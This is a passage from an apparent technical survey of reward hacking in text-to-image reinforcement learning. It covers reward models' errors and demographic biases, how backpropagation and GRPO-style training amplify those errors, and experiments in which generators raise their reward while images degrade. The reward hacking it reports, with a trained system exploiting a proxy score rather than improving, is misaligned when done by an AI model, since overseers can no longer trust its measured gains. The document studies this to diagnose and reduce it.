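These figures concern votes on generators, and a reward model trained on votes could match the checklist better or worse than the votes do. The direct evidence is a training run with HPSv3 as the only reward, in which the generator's checklist score fell by roughly 14%.

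### Malformed images

The Arena checklist concerns what an image contains, but an image can contain everything in the prompt and still be malformed. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs of images. Each pair has one image that people judged clean and one they judged malformed, both for the same prompt. A scorer earns 1 for a pair if the clean image scores higher, 0 if the malformed one does, and 0.5 for a tie. Its accuracy is the average over all pairs, so a scorer that guesses or gives every image the same score would get about 0.5.

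| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Malformed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |

Grounding DINO is an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present, and ORM is a vision-language model trained to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

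With 202 pairs, a scorer that picks at random would usually score within about 0.07 of 0.5. HPSv2 is within that range, so the test gives no evidence that it distinguishes clean images from malformed ones. The aesthetic score is just below the range, which suggests a slight tendency to favor the malformed image.

ImageReward and UnifiedReward have nearly the same accuracy but make different errors. ImageReward almost always ranks one image above the other, and it ranks the malformed image higher in 31% of pairs. UnifiedReward does so in only 12%, but it gives both images the same score in 46%. Excluding ties, UnifiedReward is right 78% of the time and ImageReward 68%. Wrong rankings are worse for training than ties, because they reward the generator for producing the defect rather than just failing to penalize it.

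Hong and colleagues include a pair of images for the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", one clean and one malformed. The HPSv2 score is 0.227 for the clean image and 0.290 for the malformed one. The ORM score also rises, from 0.60 to 1.0, even though it is supposed to measure only how well the image matches the prompt. Although examples like this are chosen to make a point, they show that a defect can raise two quite different scores at once.

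Another test gives nearly the opposite result. *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints figures from MJ-Bench, a benchmark with separate pairs for artifacts, prompt alignment and safety. With ties left out, PickScore chose correctly in 90% of the artifact pairs, HPSv2.1 in 94% and the aesthetic score in 93%. On prompt alignment, PickScore was correct in only 65% of pairs and HPSv2.1 in 70%. Leaving out ties raises some of these scores. With ties included, HPSv2.1 drops to 67% on artifacts, still well above the result Hong and colleagues reported for its predecessor.

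The most likely explanation is that the two collections contain different defects. A reward model may easily detect damage that makes the whole picture uglier, yet miss a fused hand or a table with an impossible leg in an otherwise attractive image. If so, Hong and colleagues' result applies to the kind of structural defects they collected, not to artifacts in general. Their test is also small, and it would be valuable to repeat it independently on images from other generators.

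### Scores that fall as images get richer

Reward models can also underrate images that people like. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to expand short prompts into more detailed ones, ran recent generators on the detailed prompts, and scored the resulting images against the original short prompts. They report that CLIP, ImageReward and PickScore tend to score these images lower than simpler ones that show only what the short prompt describes.

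Their explanation divides the information in an image into the part that it shares with the text and everything else. Write M for the shared part, E for the extra visual information, such as texture and atmosphere, and T for the information in the text. They approximate CLIP's score as

M / √(T · (M + E))

Suppose the prompt contains 4 units of information. A plain image conveys 3 of them and adds 1 of its own, for a total of 4, so its score is 3/√(4 · 4) = 0.75. A richer image conveys 3.6 units of the prompt and adds 5.4, for a total of 9, so its score is 3.6/√(4 · 9) = 0.60. The richer image conveys more of what the user asked for but scores lower because its extra detail increases the denominator.

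This is only an analogy with CLIP's cosine similarity. CLIP's vectors don't measure information in units, and ImageReward doesn't compute a cosine similarity, so the formula can't directly explain ImageReward's scores.

The accuracy figures in the same paper suggest that the effect is a tendency rather than a rule. Ba and colleagues built triplets from 360,000 Pick-a-Pic prompts, each containing the losing image, the winning image and a new image made from an expanded prompt. CLIP scored the new image above the old winner in 53% of cases, ImageReward in 58%, HPSv2 in 72% and PickScore in 75%. So reward models fitted to votes usually gave the richer image the higher score.

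It is also unclear whether the remaining cases are errors. Ba and colleagues assume that the new image ranks first in every triplet, but they didn't ask people to compare it with the old winner. The expanded prompt may have added things the user didn't want. If someone asked for a cup on a table, a candlelit café scene may be a worse answer, and a reward model that penalizes it is measuring prompt adherence correctly. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of richness, because the prompts and the generators changed together.

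### Attractive faces and demographic drift

A preference vote can depend on things unrelated to image quality or the prompt, such as how attractive a face is. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces by either image quality or aesthetic preference. Participants believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. They later rated each face's attractiveness. The analysis compared only the two real photographs in each set, so that generation flaws couldn't influence the result. People tended to rank the more attractive face higher under both instructions (p = 0.0018 for quality and p = 0.0006 for aesthetic preference), and the effect was stronger when they ranked by aesthetic preference (p = 0.028).

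Mannering and colleagues tested whether reward models had learned the same tendency. They took 100 photographs of faces and used an editing model to vary 40 attributes, such as hair color, glasses and attractiveness, one at a time, producing 16,000 images. They then used the reward models to score each image with the caption "a photo of a face" and calculated how strongly each model's scores correlated with the strength of each edit.

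| Reward model | Correlation with the attractiveness edit | Rank among the 40 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1 |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4 |

Two scorers, CLIP and the aesthetic predictor, served as controls, and attractiveness was not among the five strongest correlates for either. CLIP is the better control because the aesthetic predictor learned from people's ratings, though not from their votes between pairs of images. Several of the reward models, including MPS, started from CLIP, so the contrast suggests that the preference for attractive faces came from the votes.

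The correlations are smaller under more realistic conditions. On real photographs, HPSv3's score correlates with attractiveness at 0.35, or about 12% of the variation in the score. On 50,000 faces from five generators, scored with the prompts that produced them, the correlations for four reward models range from 0.07 to 0.35. When the edited photographs have detailed captions, ImageReward's correlation disappears, while the others usually shrink but remain. ImageReward's correlation may disappear because its instructions put the least weight on personal taste.

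The bias can outweigh an explicit request. Mannering and colleagues gave several generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and used HPSv2.1 to adjust their starting noise, leaving their weights unchanged. A separate classifier rated the attractiveness of the faces from one generator, PixArt-α, from 0 to 1. The average rating rose from 0.15 to 0.87, and the HPSv2.1 score rose too.

Abdel Magid and colleagues looked for similar effects of race and gender by scoring sets of images that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown, using a range of prompts. HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest on average, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". For prompts that named an occupation, the scores tended to follow employment statistics, with images of women scoring higher for jobs held mostly by women. A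 reward model can therefore penalize an image for showing a person of a less typical race or gender, even when the prompt specifies neither.

They also adjusted the starting noise to raise each score, again without training the generators. The prompts, such as "a photo of a doctor", didn't specify race or gender. When the initial image showed a non-White person, raising the HPSv2 score changed it to a person classified as White 89% of the time, compared with 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP. When prompts did name the person's race and gender, raising the PickScore score increased the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. This is consistent with MJ-Bench, where PickScore scored the safe image higher in only 42% of safety pairs, excluding ties.

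The shift toward White faces is probably not due to the reward models alone. The generators rarely produce, for example, an Asian woman from the prompt "a photo of a doctor", so Abdel Magid and colleagues had to search for unusual starting noise that would. Almost any change to that noise might bring back the generator's usual output. The researchers also classified race by comparing CLIP vectors, so they could have mistaken a change in lighting or style for a change in the person. Neither problem explains why the shift was more than twice as common under HPSv2 as under CLIP, or why images of Black, Latino and Asian people kept their classification more often when the same procedure lowered the reward score instead of raising it.

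## How training finds and amplifies the reward model's errors

Tests on existing images show how often a reward model errs, but training also searches for higher scores by making thousands of small changes to the generator. Which errors this search reaches depends partly on how each update uses the score. Reward backpropagation uses the gradient of the score, while policy-gradient methods use only the score itself.

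### Following the gradient of the score

Write x_0(θ) for the image that a generator with weights θ makes from a given prompt and starting noise. Reward backpropagation maximizes the average of r(x_0(θ), c). The chain rule splits its gradient into two factors:

∇_θ r = (∂x_0/∂θ)ᵀ · ∇_x r(x_0, c)

For each pixel value, the factor ∇_x r gives the change in the score if that value rose slightly. The other factor describes how each weight affects each pixel value. The update adds a small multiple of ∇_θ r to the weights.

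Passing the gradient through dozens of denoising steps takes a great deal of memory, so most methods cut the path short. ReFL, the method of Xu and colleagues, stops at a late step t and predicts the clean image in one go:

x̂_0 = [x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t, c)] / √ᾱ_t

It scores this prediction and sends the gradient back through it. DRaFT-K runs the sampler to the end and sends the gradient back through only the last K steps, often just one or two. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that early steps determine an image's overall structure and late steps refine its details. Both methods therefore get their training signal mainly from the steps that set texture and color, although the same weights also run the early steps.

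A 512 × 512 color image has 786,432 pixel values. Suppose that changing any one of them by one brightness level, out of 256, moves the reward model's score by one millionth. If every value changes by one level in a random direction, the effects nearly cancel and the score typically moves by less than 0.001. But the gradient gives the direction that raises the score for each value, and if every value moves one level in that direction, the score rises by 0.79. With that difference in scores, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 69% of people would choose the altered image, although hardly anyone could tell the two apart.

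Training changes weights that all prompts share rather than setting pixels one by one, so it can exploit only patterns that the generator can learn to produce repeatedly.

### Steep places in the score

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking to adversarial examples, images with changes too small for people to notice that nevertheless make a classifier give a different answer. They measure how sensitive a reward model is by its sharpness, the largest drop in score within a small distance ρ of an image, averaged over images:

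S = E[ r(x) − min over ‖δ‖ < ρ of r(x + δ) ]

In practice, the drop in score is estimated by taking a single step of length ρ against the gradient. For small ρ, the drop is about ρ times the length of the gradient, so S mainly measures how steep the score is.

Kim and Sim tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT-K, using HPSv2 as the reward. Throughout training, they tracked sharpness, which is how steep HPSv2's score is around the generator's images. When sharpness was higher, PickScore and ImageReward, which they had not used as rewards, tended to rate the images lower (correlations of −0.80 and −0.67, respectively).

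This evidence is weaker than the correlations suggest. Two quantities that both drift during training will correlate even if neither affects the other. Kim and Sim use PickScore and ImageReward as proxies for human preference, and they didn't test whether people can see the changes that raise the score. That part of their explanation rests on the analogy with adversarial examples.

Their remedy, which trains on the lowest score near each image, provides some support for this explanation because it raised the held-out scores of all four backpropagation methods they tried on this generator. But it also raised the score used for training, so it may have improved the optimization in general as well as keeping the generator from exploiting sharp places.

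Training also needs a stopping point. Backpropagation methods commonly minimize C − r(x, c), where C is the same constant for all prompts. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a common target causes reward hacking because the highest attainable score differs between prompts. But C has no effect on the gradient of this loss, so its value can't be the cause. A more convincing version of the argument is that the loss keeps pushing a prompt's score up even after its images are about as good as they can be, when the only way left to raise the score is through the reward model's errors.

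In one run, Ba and colleagues trained on CLIP's score alone. After 200 steps, that score was up 3.4% and the HPS score had barely changed. By step 400, the CLIP score was up 7.3%, but the HPS score was down 2.8%. CLIP is a weak stand-in for human preference, so the HPS score may start to fall later in training with a better reward model.

### Learning from the final score alone

Policy-gradient methods don't need a differentiable reward, so they also work with object detectors and text recognition. In DDPO, an early method of this kind, the network predicts a center μ_θ for the next, slightly cleaner image, and the sampler draws that image from a bell curve around it. The gradient of the expected reward is

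E[ r(x_0, c) · Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ]

When an image scores high, training makes every step that led to it more probable by moving the center of that step's bell curve toward the image the sampler drew at that step. In practice, developers first subtract an average score, so the steps that led to a below-average image become less probable. DPOK uses the same kind of gradient and adds a KL penalty.

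Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO brought this approach to flow models by adding noise to their deterministic steps. With v_θ for the predicted velocity, a step from s to s + h becomes

x_{s+h} = x_s + h·v_θ − [σ²h / 2(1 − s)]·n̂ + σ√h·ε

where n̂ = x_s − s·v_θ is the network's estimate of the noise in the image, and ε is fresh noise. The step removes slightly more of the old noise than the ordinary sampler would and puts new noise in its place. Flow-GRPO makes σ largest early in the process. DanceGRPO keeps σ constant and starts all the images in a group from the same noise.

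For each prompt, both methods generate a group of G images and turn the scores into advantages:

A_i = (r_i − mean score) / (standard deviation of the scores)

They then maximize the average, over images and steps, of

min( q·A, clip(q, 1 − κ, 1 + κ)·A )

The ratio q is the probability of a step under the current generator divided by its probability when the generator made the image. The clip function limits q to a narrow range around 1. Once a step behind an above-average image has become more than 1 + κ times as probable, raising its probability further brings no gain. Likewise, once q falls below the lower limit for a step behind a below-average image, reducing the step's probability further brings no gain.

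Policy gradients can reinforce only differences that occur among the generated images. A group of 24 images is very unlikely to contain the coordinated pixel patterns that following the reward model's gradient would produce. Colors, backgrounds and faces do vary within a group, and a particular color, background or type of face can become more common if images with it tend to score higher.

The update doesn't identify which feature earned the score. If an image scores highest because of a well-drawn hand and also happens to have an empty background, training makes both more likely. Accidental pairings like this average out over many groups, unless the reward model consistently gives higher scores to images with empty backgrounds.

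Flow-GRPO gives every step of a run the same advantage, and Liu and colleagues describe several attempts to assign credit more precisely. One of them, DenseGRPO, scores the clean image that the network predicts at each intermediate step. This can introduce distribution shift from the start of training. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) show in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* that early predictions are blurry, and argue that such images fall outside what networks like CLIP were trained to judge. They instead train a critic, a network that estimates the eventual score directly from the noisy latent.

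Liang and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using HPSv2.1 as the reward. In 300 iterations, with the same number of images per iteration, DDPO raised the score from 0.173 to 0.275, GRPO to 0.378, and the method with the critic to 0.391. These figures don't measure how much of the rise is hacking, but they show that the same number of training steps can produce very different amounts of optimization.

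DiffusionNFT avoids step probabilities. It generates complete images and divides them by score into positive and negative examples. It then adds noise to them, as in ordinary training, and adjusts the network to fit the positive examples better and the negative ones worse. Liu and colleagues report in their survey that it is 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO. It needs neither clipping nor a noisy sampler, but the reward model's scores still determine which images count as positive. If a malformed image scores higher than a clean one, DiffusionNFT can learn from that error too, possibly faster than Flow-GRPO does.

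### How near-ties become strong signals

Suppose a reward model gives three images for the same prompt scores of 0.300, 0.301 and 0.302. Subtracting the mean (0.301) and dividing by the standard deviation (about 0.0008) gives advantages of −1.2, 0 and +1.2. Scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 produce the same advantages, so training treats the two groups alike, even though the second may reflect a real difference in quality and the first may reflect only the reward model's sensitivity to a slightly different crop.

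The formula makes the squared advantages in any group add up to G, the number of images, unless all the scores are equal. A prompt whose images people couldn't rank therefore produces advantages as large overall as those from a prompt with an obvious winner.

Since β matters only relative to the scale of the scores, dividing them by a small standard deviation also weakens the KL penalty. The three near-tied images in the example thus have an effective β 100 times smaller than the images with clearly different scores. (This treats the standard deviation as fixed. It actually changes during training, and it can shrink as the images for a prompt become more alike.)

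He and colleagues observe that reward models often give very similar scores to comparable images in a group. They blame over-optimization on the resulting near-zero standard deviation, which magnifies differences that are often meaningless. Pref-GRPO, another method for flow models, calls the result an "illusory advantage". According to He and colleagues, it replaces the scores with win rates from a model that compares pairs of images.

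Win rates don't remove the amplification by themselves. Three images ranked without ties have win rates of 0, 0.5 and 1, which again become −1.2, 0 and +1.2 after normalization. Using win rates helps only if the pairwise model ranks near-ties more accurately than the original score does.

The survey by Liu and colleagues reports the opposite concern from work on a method called Pro-GRPO, that tightly clustered scores leave almost no gradient. Both problems can happen because programmers commonly add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The advantages vanish if the scores differ by much less than that constant, but if they differ by more, even a tiny difference becomes a full-sized advantage.

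He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without the division, using no KL penalty. They used OCR accuracy as the reward in one pair of runs and GenEval in the other.

| Run | Trained score | PickScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | OCR 0.58, GenEval 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 |
| OCR reward, with division | OCR 0.93 | 21.82 | 8.11 |
| OCR reward, without division | OCR 0.92 | 22.05 | 8.32 |
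| GenEval reward, with division | GenEval 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 |
| GenEval reward, without division | GenEval 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 |

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation barely lowered the trained score. It recovered 40% of the PickScore loss in the OCR runs and 29% in the GenEval runs, but only 13% and 6% of the HPSv3 loss. The division therefore looks like a contributing cause of these losses, but probably not the main one.

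Even this may overstate the role of noise. OCR accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, and dividing by it at least doubles the advantages. The runs without division may have done better partly because their updates were smaller. OCR accuracy and GenEval also score images by fixed rules, while meaningless near-ties are a concern most directly for reward models fitted to human choices.

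### Faults in clipping and sampling

*GRPO-Guard* traces part of the problem to the clipping rule. Let d be the distance that an update has moved the center of a step's bell curve, measured in units of the noise the sampler adds at that step. The paper's derivation then reduces to

log q = −d²/2 − d·z

where z is a random number from the standard bell curve. The term −d²/2 pulls the ratio below 1, and it grows faster than the random term. At d = 0.1, the ratio still exceeds 1 for 48% of draws. At d = 1 the share is 31%, and at d = 4 only 2%. An upper limit on q therefore has little to act on once the center has moved far.

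The ratios recorded in a Flow-GRPO run fit this account. None exceeded the upper limit at any step, but many fell below the lower limit at the last step. The limits therefore restrained some updates away from low-scoring images but none toward high-scoring ones. Gradients also varied about twentyfold between steps and were largest when little noise remained, so the steps that refine detail had the most influence.

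The average of log q is negative for any two different distributions, because it equals minus their KL divergence. The negative shift therefore occurs in language models too, although *GRPO-Guard* presents it as a difference between them and image generators. The two more likely differ in the size of the shift, since an image latent has many thousands of values and small shifts in each can add up to a large d.

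The paper's correction removes the shift and evens out the gradients between steps. To test whether the correction preserved image quality, the paper combined HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward into a single held-out score, on which the untuned generator scores 1.

| Reward used to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Trained score: Flow-GRPO / corrected | Held-out score: Flow-GRPO / corrected |
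|---|---|---|
| OCR accuracy | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.88 / 0.99 |
| GenEval | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.84 / 0.89 |
| PickScore | 23.1 / 23.3 | 1.16 / 1.20 |

The correction prevented nearly all of the decline in the OCR run and about a third in the GenEval run. Both versions used the same reward, so the reward alone can't explain the whole decline. Clipping's share is less certain because the corrected runs also used a learning rate one-third as large. In a separate comparison on the OCR task, correcting only the shift in the ratio slowed the decline considerably. *GRPO-Guard* acknowledges that its method can't eliminate reward hacking caused by flaws in the reward model.

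The sampler can also cause errors. According to *GRPO-Guard*, work on a method called Flow-CPS found that the samplers of Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO leave too much noise in the image, which makes the rewards inaccurate. For example, after a noisy step with s = 0.5, h = 0.1 and σ = 0.7, the noise should have a standard deviation of 0.40. Even if the network's predictions are perfect, the step formula leaves old noise with a standard deviation of 0.351 and adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.221, for a total of √(0.351² + 0.221²), or about 0.415.

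The excess noise at each step shrinks with the square of the step size, so it matters most when training uses few steps to save time. The reward model then scores noisier images than users would get from the ordinary sampler. Training may reward changes that only compensate for the extra noise and would be useless or harmful without it.

### Whether backpropagation is more prone to hacking

On theoretical grounds, backpropagation should cause more reward hacking than random sampling, because its gradient points directly to combinations of small pixel changes that sampling would almost never produce. If the reward model wrongly gives high scores to many of these combinations, backpropagation should find them sooner.

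The results vary a great deal between backpropagation methods, however. Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with four of them, always with HPSv2 as the reward. AlignProp and DRTune, like ReFL and DRaFT, pass the reward's gradient back through denoising steps. On prompts from HPSv2's own test set, the scores were:

| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
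| DRaFT | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| DRTune | 34.93 | 21.91 | 0.842 |

ReFL and DRTune raised HPSv2.1 the most and also had the largest gains on the two held-out scores. PickScore fell only under AlignProp, which raised HPSv2.1 the least. Backpropagation can evidently reach a high reward without lowering the held-out scores, at least in runs of this length.

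The sharp declines under policy gradients don't settle the question either. They came from training on OCR accuracy and GenEval, rewards that measure only a few properties of an image and that ordinary backpropagation can't use. When Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore, which both kinds of method can use, the combined held-out score rose by 16%, although *GRPO-Guard* reports visible signs of hacking in those images.

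None of these studies makes a controlled comparison between backpropagation and policy gradients. Kim and Sim tested only backpropagation and left policy gradients to future work. Liang and colleagues compared DDPO, GRPO and their own critic-based method, but their main experiments had no backpropagation baseline. A fair test would train the same generator on the same differentiable reward with both kinds of method, then have people compare the images at equal reward scores. Comparing them after equal numbers of steps would mostly penalize the faster optimizer. The claim that backpropagation is more prone to reward hacking is plausible given how it works, but it hasn't been tested this way.

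## What happened to the images in experiments

Several research groups have trained generators on a fixed reward for hundreds or thousands of steps and then examined the images. The reward score nearly always rose. It is harder to establish whether the images improved, because that depends on who or what judges them.

### How researchers detect reward hacking

Ba and colleagues describe reward hacking as the score rising while people find the images worse, so the most direct test is to have people compare images from before and after tuning. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) asks raters which image in each set better matches the prompt, especially any requested text, and separately which looks better. A generator that makes prettier images with the wrong text would win on looks but lose on matching the prompt, a loss that a single overall vote could hide. The raters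 were the paper's own authors, so their votes aren't an independent check.

Human votes are too slow and expensive to collect throughout a long run, so many groups instead use a general vision-language model to rate single images or choose between two. Others rely on held-out metrics, which cost the least but are informative only if their errors differ from those of the training reward. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), for example, measures image quality with ImageReward, PickScore and the aesthetic score because it uses none of them in training.

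A held-out metric can share errors with the training reward, even if the two have different names. Suppose the training score is the sum of an image's true quality, an error that the held-out metric shares, and an error of its own, and that these three parts are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Images that score 3 points above average are then, on average, 1 point better in true quality and 1 point higher on each error. The held-out metric includes both true quality and the shared error, so it shows an average gain of 2 points, twice the real one. If training then mainly exploits the shared error, both scores can rise while the images get worse.

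Two reward models can share errors because they were trained on some of the same votes, as HPSv2 and HPSv3 were, or because they started from the same kind of network, as PickScore and HPSv2 did. They can also measure the same property. For example, *GDRO* (2026) used UnifiedReward to rate the prompt alignment, coherence and style of images from a generator trained on GenEval, the object-detector test. The alignment rating rose with the GenEval reward, and therefore with the degree of hacking. Anyone who looked only at that rating would have concluded that the images were improving. *GDRO* proposes a corrected score that combines the trained reward with a UnifiedReward score that falls as hacking gets worse, but notes that it tracks hacking only roughly.

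### Rewards for looks and rewards for content

Hong and colleagues trained one generator, Janus-Pro, separately on three rewards: HPSv2, the object detector Grounding DINO, and ORM, which judges whether an image matches its prompt. Janus-Pro is an autoregressive model, not a diffusion model, so it produces an image piece by piece, as a language model produces text. Its failures therefore can't come from denoising steps or noisy samplers, and they are better evidence about the rewards than about diffusion training.

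Each run lasted about 3,000 steps. Training on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 and aesthetic scores but clearly lowered the scores for correct composition and for matching the prompt. The metrics in this run began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM steadily raised the scores used for training but lowered HPSv2, the aesthetic score and another measure of image quality. No reward consistently raised PickScore or UnifiedReward.

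Training with HPSv2 produced vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colors, while the other two rewards produced simple scenes built around easily recognizable objects. Every run produced some malformed images, including distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Combining HPSv2 with Grounding DINO made the gains more even but didn't remove these defects.

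Hong and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the images on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some knowledge of the world. For one prompt, about the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, a correct image shows mooncakes.

| Generator and reward | Consistency with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-1B, untuned | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| HPSv2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
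| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 |
| Janus-Pro-7B, untuned | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| ORM | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |

Training the smaller generator, with 1 billion parameters, on any of the rewards raised all of GPT-4o's ratings of its images, even when the reward was flawed. Training the larger generator, with 7 billion parameters, on HPSv2 led to the expected tradeoff, as its images looked better but were less realistic and matched the prompt less closely. The larger generator may have had less room for real improvement, so that training reached the reward's errors sooner, but two generators are too few to establish this.

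The evidence also doesn't show that the rewards caused malformed objects, because untuned generators draw misshapen rackets and extra limbs too. Hong and colleagues built a separate detector for such defects and applied it throughout training. No reward meaningfully improved the detector's score, which shows only that the rewards failed to remove the defects.

### Preference training on stronger generators

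*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* trained two much stronger generators, FLUX.2-dev with 32 billion parameters and Ideogram 4 with 9.3 billion. Both are flow models. The preference reward was either PickScore or the paper's own Arena reward model, the one fitted to about 5 million votes. Training took 150 updates with DiffusionNFT and a small KL penalty, and each update used 24 new images for each of 48 prompts.

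Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared the tuned generator's images with those of the frozen base model on 1,000 prompts from Arena users. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and a split verdict counted as half a win. A win rate of 0.5 therefore means tuning made the images neither better nor worse overall. GPT-5.4 was a second judge.

| Generator | Preference reward | Win rate, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Win rate, GPT-5.4 |
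|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | Arena reward model | 0.507 | 0.417 |
| FLUX.2-dev | PickScore | 0.461 | 0.517 |
| Ideogram 4 | Arena reward model | 0.266 | 0.285 |
| Ideogram 4 | PickScore | 0.334 | 0.403 |

For FLUX.2-dev, the two judges differ on which reward did more harm. Each rates one run clearly worse than the base model and the other indistinguishable from it, given 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.025. The results show no convincing improvement from either reward and don't establish which one is better.

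Ideogram 4 declined much more, according to both judges. In Gemini's comparisons, the generator trained on the Arena reward model lost almost three times for every win. However, the Ideogram runs also included a reward for correctly rendered text, which the researchers added because tuning could badly damage the model's ability to render it. Preference scores alone may therefore not explain the whole decline.

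During the FLUX.2-dev runs, the reward kept increasing, while overall quality soon leveled off and then declined. With PickScore, the tuned generator was already behind the base model at the first checkpoint, after 30 updates. Gemini also judged prompt adherence and looks separately. Its results for prompt adherence fell below 0.5 with both rewards and continued to fall, while its results for looks stayed at or above 0.5 with the Arena reward model. A single score allows this trade-off between looks and prompt adherence. Prompt adherence also fell in the earlier run on HPSv3.

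The Arena reward model may have failed because of distribution shift. Its votes extended to June 2026, but they did not cover the images that FLUX.2-dev began to make during tuning. The failure could also have come from the votes themselves, if voters often overlooked missing details. A shortage of votes is an unlikely cause.

Each win rate in the table is for the best of five checkpoints, which the researchers chose using the same 1,000 prompts. This favors the tuned generators, and the final checkpoints can't have done better under Gemini. Every result comes from a single random seed. The generators trained on small images made in 10 sampling steps, while the judges saw larger images made in 48 or 50 steps, so some changes may have helped only under the training conditions. The study's live human votes covered only generators trained on a combined reward, so the evidence for these declines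 comes entirely from language-model judges.

### Unrequested text, people and styles

With the combined reward, which adds checklist scores to the preference score, FLUX.2-dev improved overall. It beat the base model in 64% of comparisons judged by Gemini and 56% of those judged by GPT-5.4. The Gemini figure may be too high because Gemini models also wrote the checklists. The researchers then examined 205 cases in which the improved generator had failed and found two recurring patterns.

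In one failure pattern, garbled or unrequested text appeared in the image. A napkin, for example, carried meaningless strings of letters although the prompt hadn't asked for any text. In the other, photorealism replaced the style the user had requested. When a prompt asked for an illustration in the style of Elsa Beskow, a Swedish picture-book author, the base model followed the style, but the tuned generator produced something closer to a photograph. These examples come from an audit of failures, so they can't show how common such images are overall. The patterns also aren't universal, since the researchers saw no clear signs of reward hacking in Ideogram 4 after training it on the same kind of reward.

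Generators in other experiments made different additions. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes a generator trained on HPSv3 that was given a prompt for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. It added a person the prompt hadn't mentioned, and the image still got a high HPSv3 score. When He and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, the images improved considerably in visual quality but gained unnecessary and sometimes unwanted details.

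*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that its reward model, which scores latents, tended to give higher scores to images with people in them. The generator trained on it sometimes inserted people into scenes where they didn't belong. The generator also drifted toward anime and illustration when the prompt didn't specify a realistic image, the opposite of the drift in the Arena audit.

The opposite style drifts suggest that each reward model, or each combination of reward model and generator, has its own biases. Unrequested people are easier to trace to the votes, because they appear with several reward models and because Mannering and colleagues found that reward models fitted to votes give attractive faces higher scores. This explanation is tentative because the papers give examples of added people but don't count them, and nobody has tested whether removing portraits from the votes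 would stop the insertions.

### Long runs with two reward models

Yang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large twice, once with DiT-Reward as the reward model and once with HPSv3. Both runs used Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty of β = 0.01. Every 60 steps, the generator made images for 2,048 prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash rated each image from 1 to 10. Both reward models had learned from the same mixture of votes, so the comparison shows how much the reward model's network matters.

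| Generator | GPT-5 rating | Gemini 3 Flash rating |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 7.29 | 6.53 |
| Trained on HPSv3, average of 18 checkpoints | 7.18 | 6.61 |
| Trained on DiT-Reward, average of 18 checkpoints | 7.41 | 7.02 |

The DiT-Reward run scored higher than the HPSv3 run at every checkpoint under both judges, with better realism and richer detail. But its average advantage over the untuned generator was small when GPT-5 was the judge, and the HPSv3 run's average was slightly below the untuned generator's. These averages cover both the good and bad parts of each run, so they understate what stopping early could have achieved.

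In the DiT-Reward run, the score used for training rose from −0.94 to 5.06 and was still climbing after both judges' ratings had peaked. By about step 1,020, Yang and colleagues saw obvious reward hacking in both runs, despite the KL penalty. Faces and objects had become rigid and turned toward the viewer, and invented details had built up. The images had also converged on the styles that each reward scored highly, and they followed the prompt less closely.

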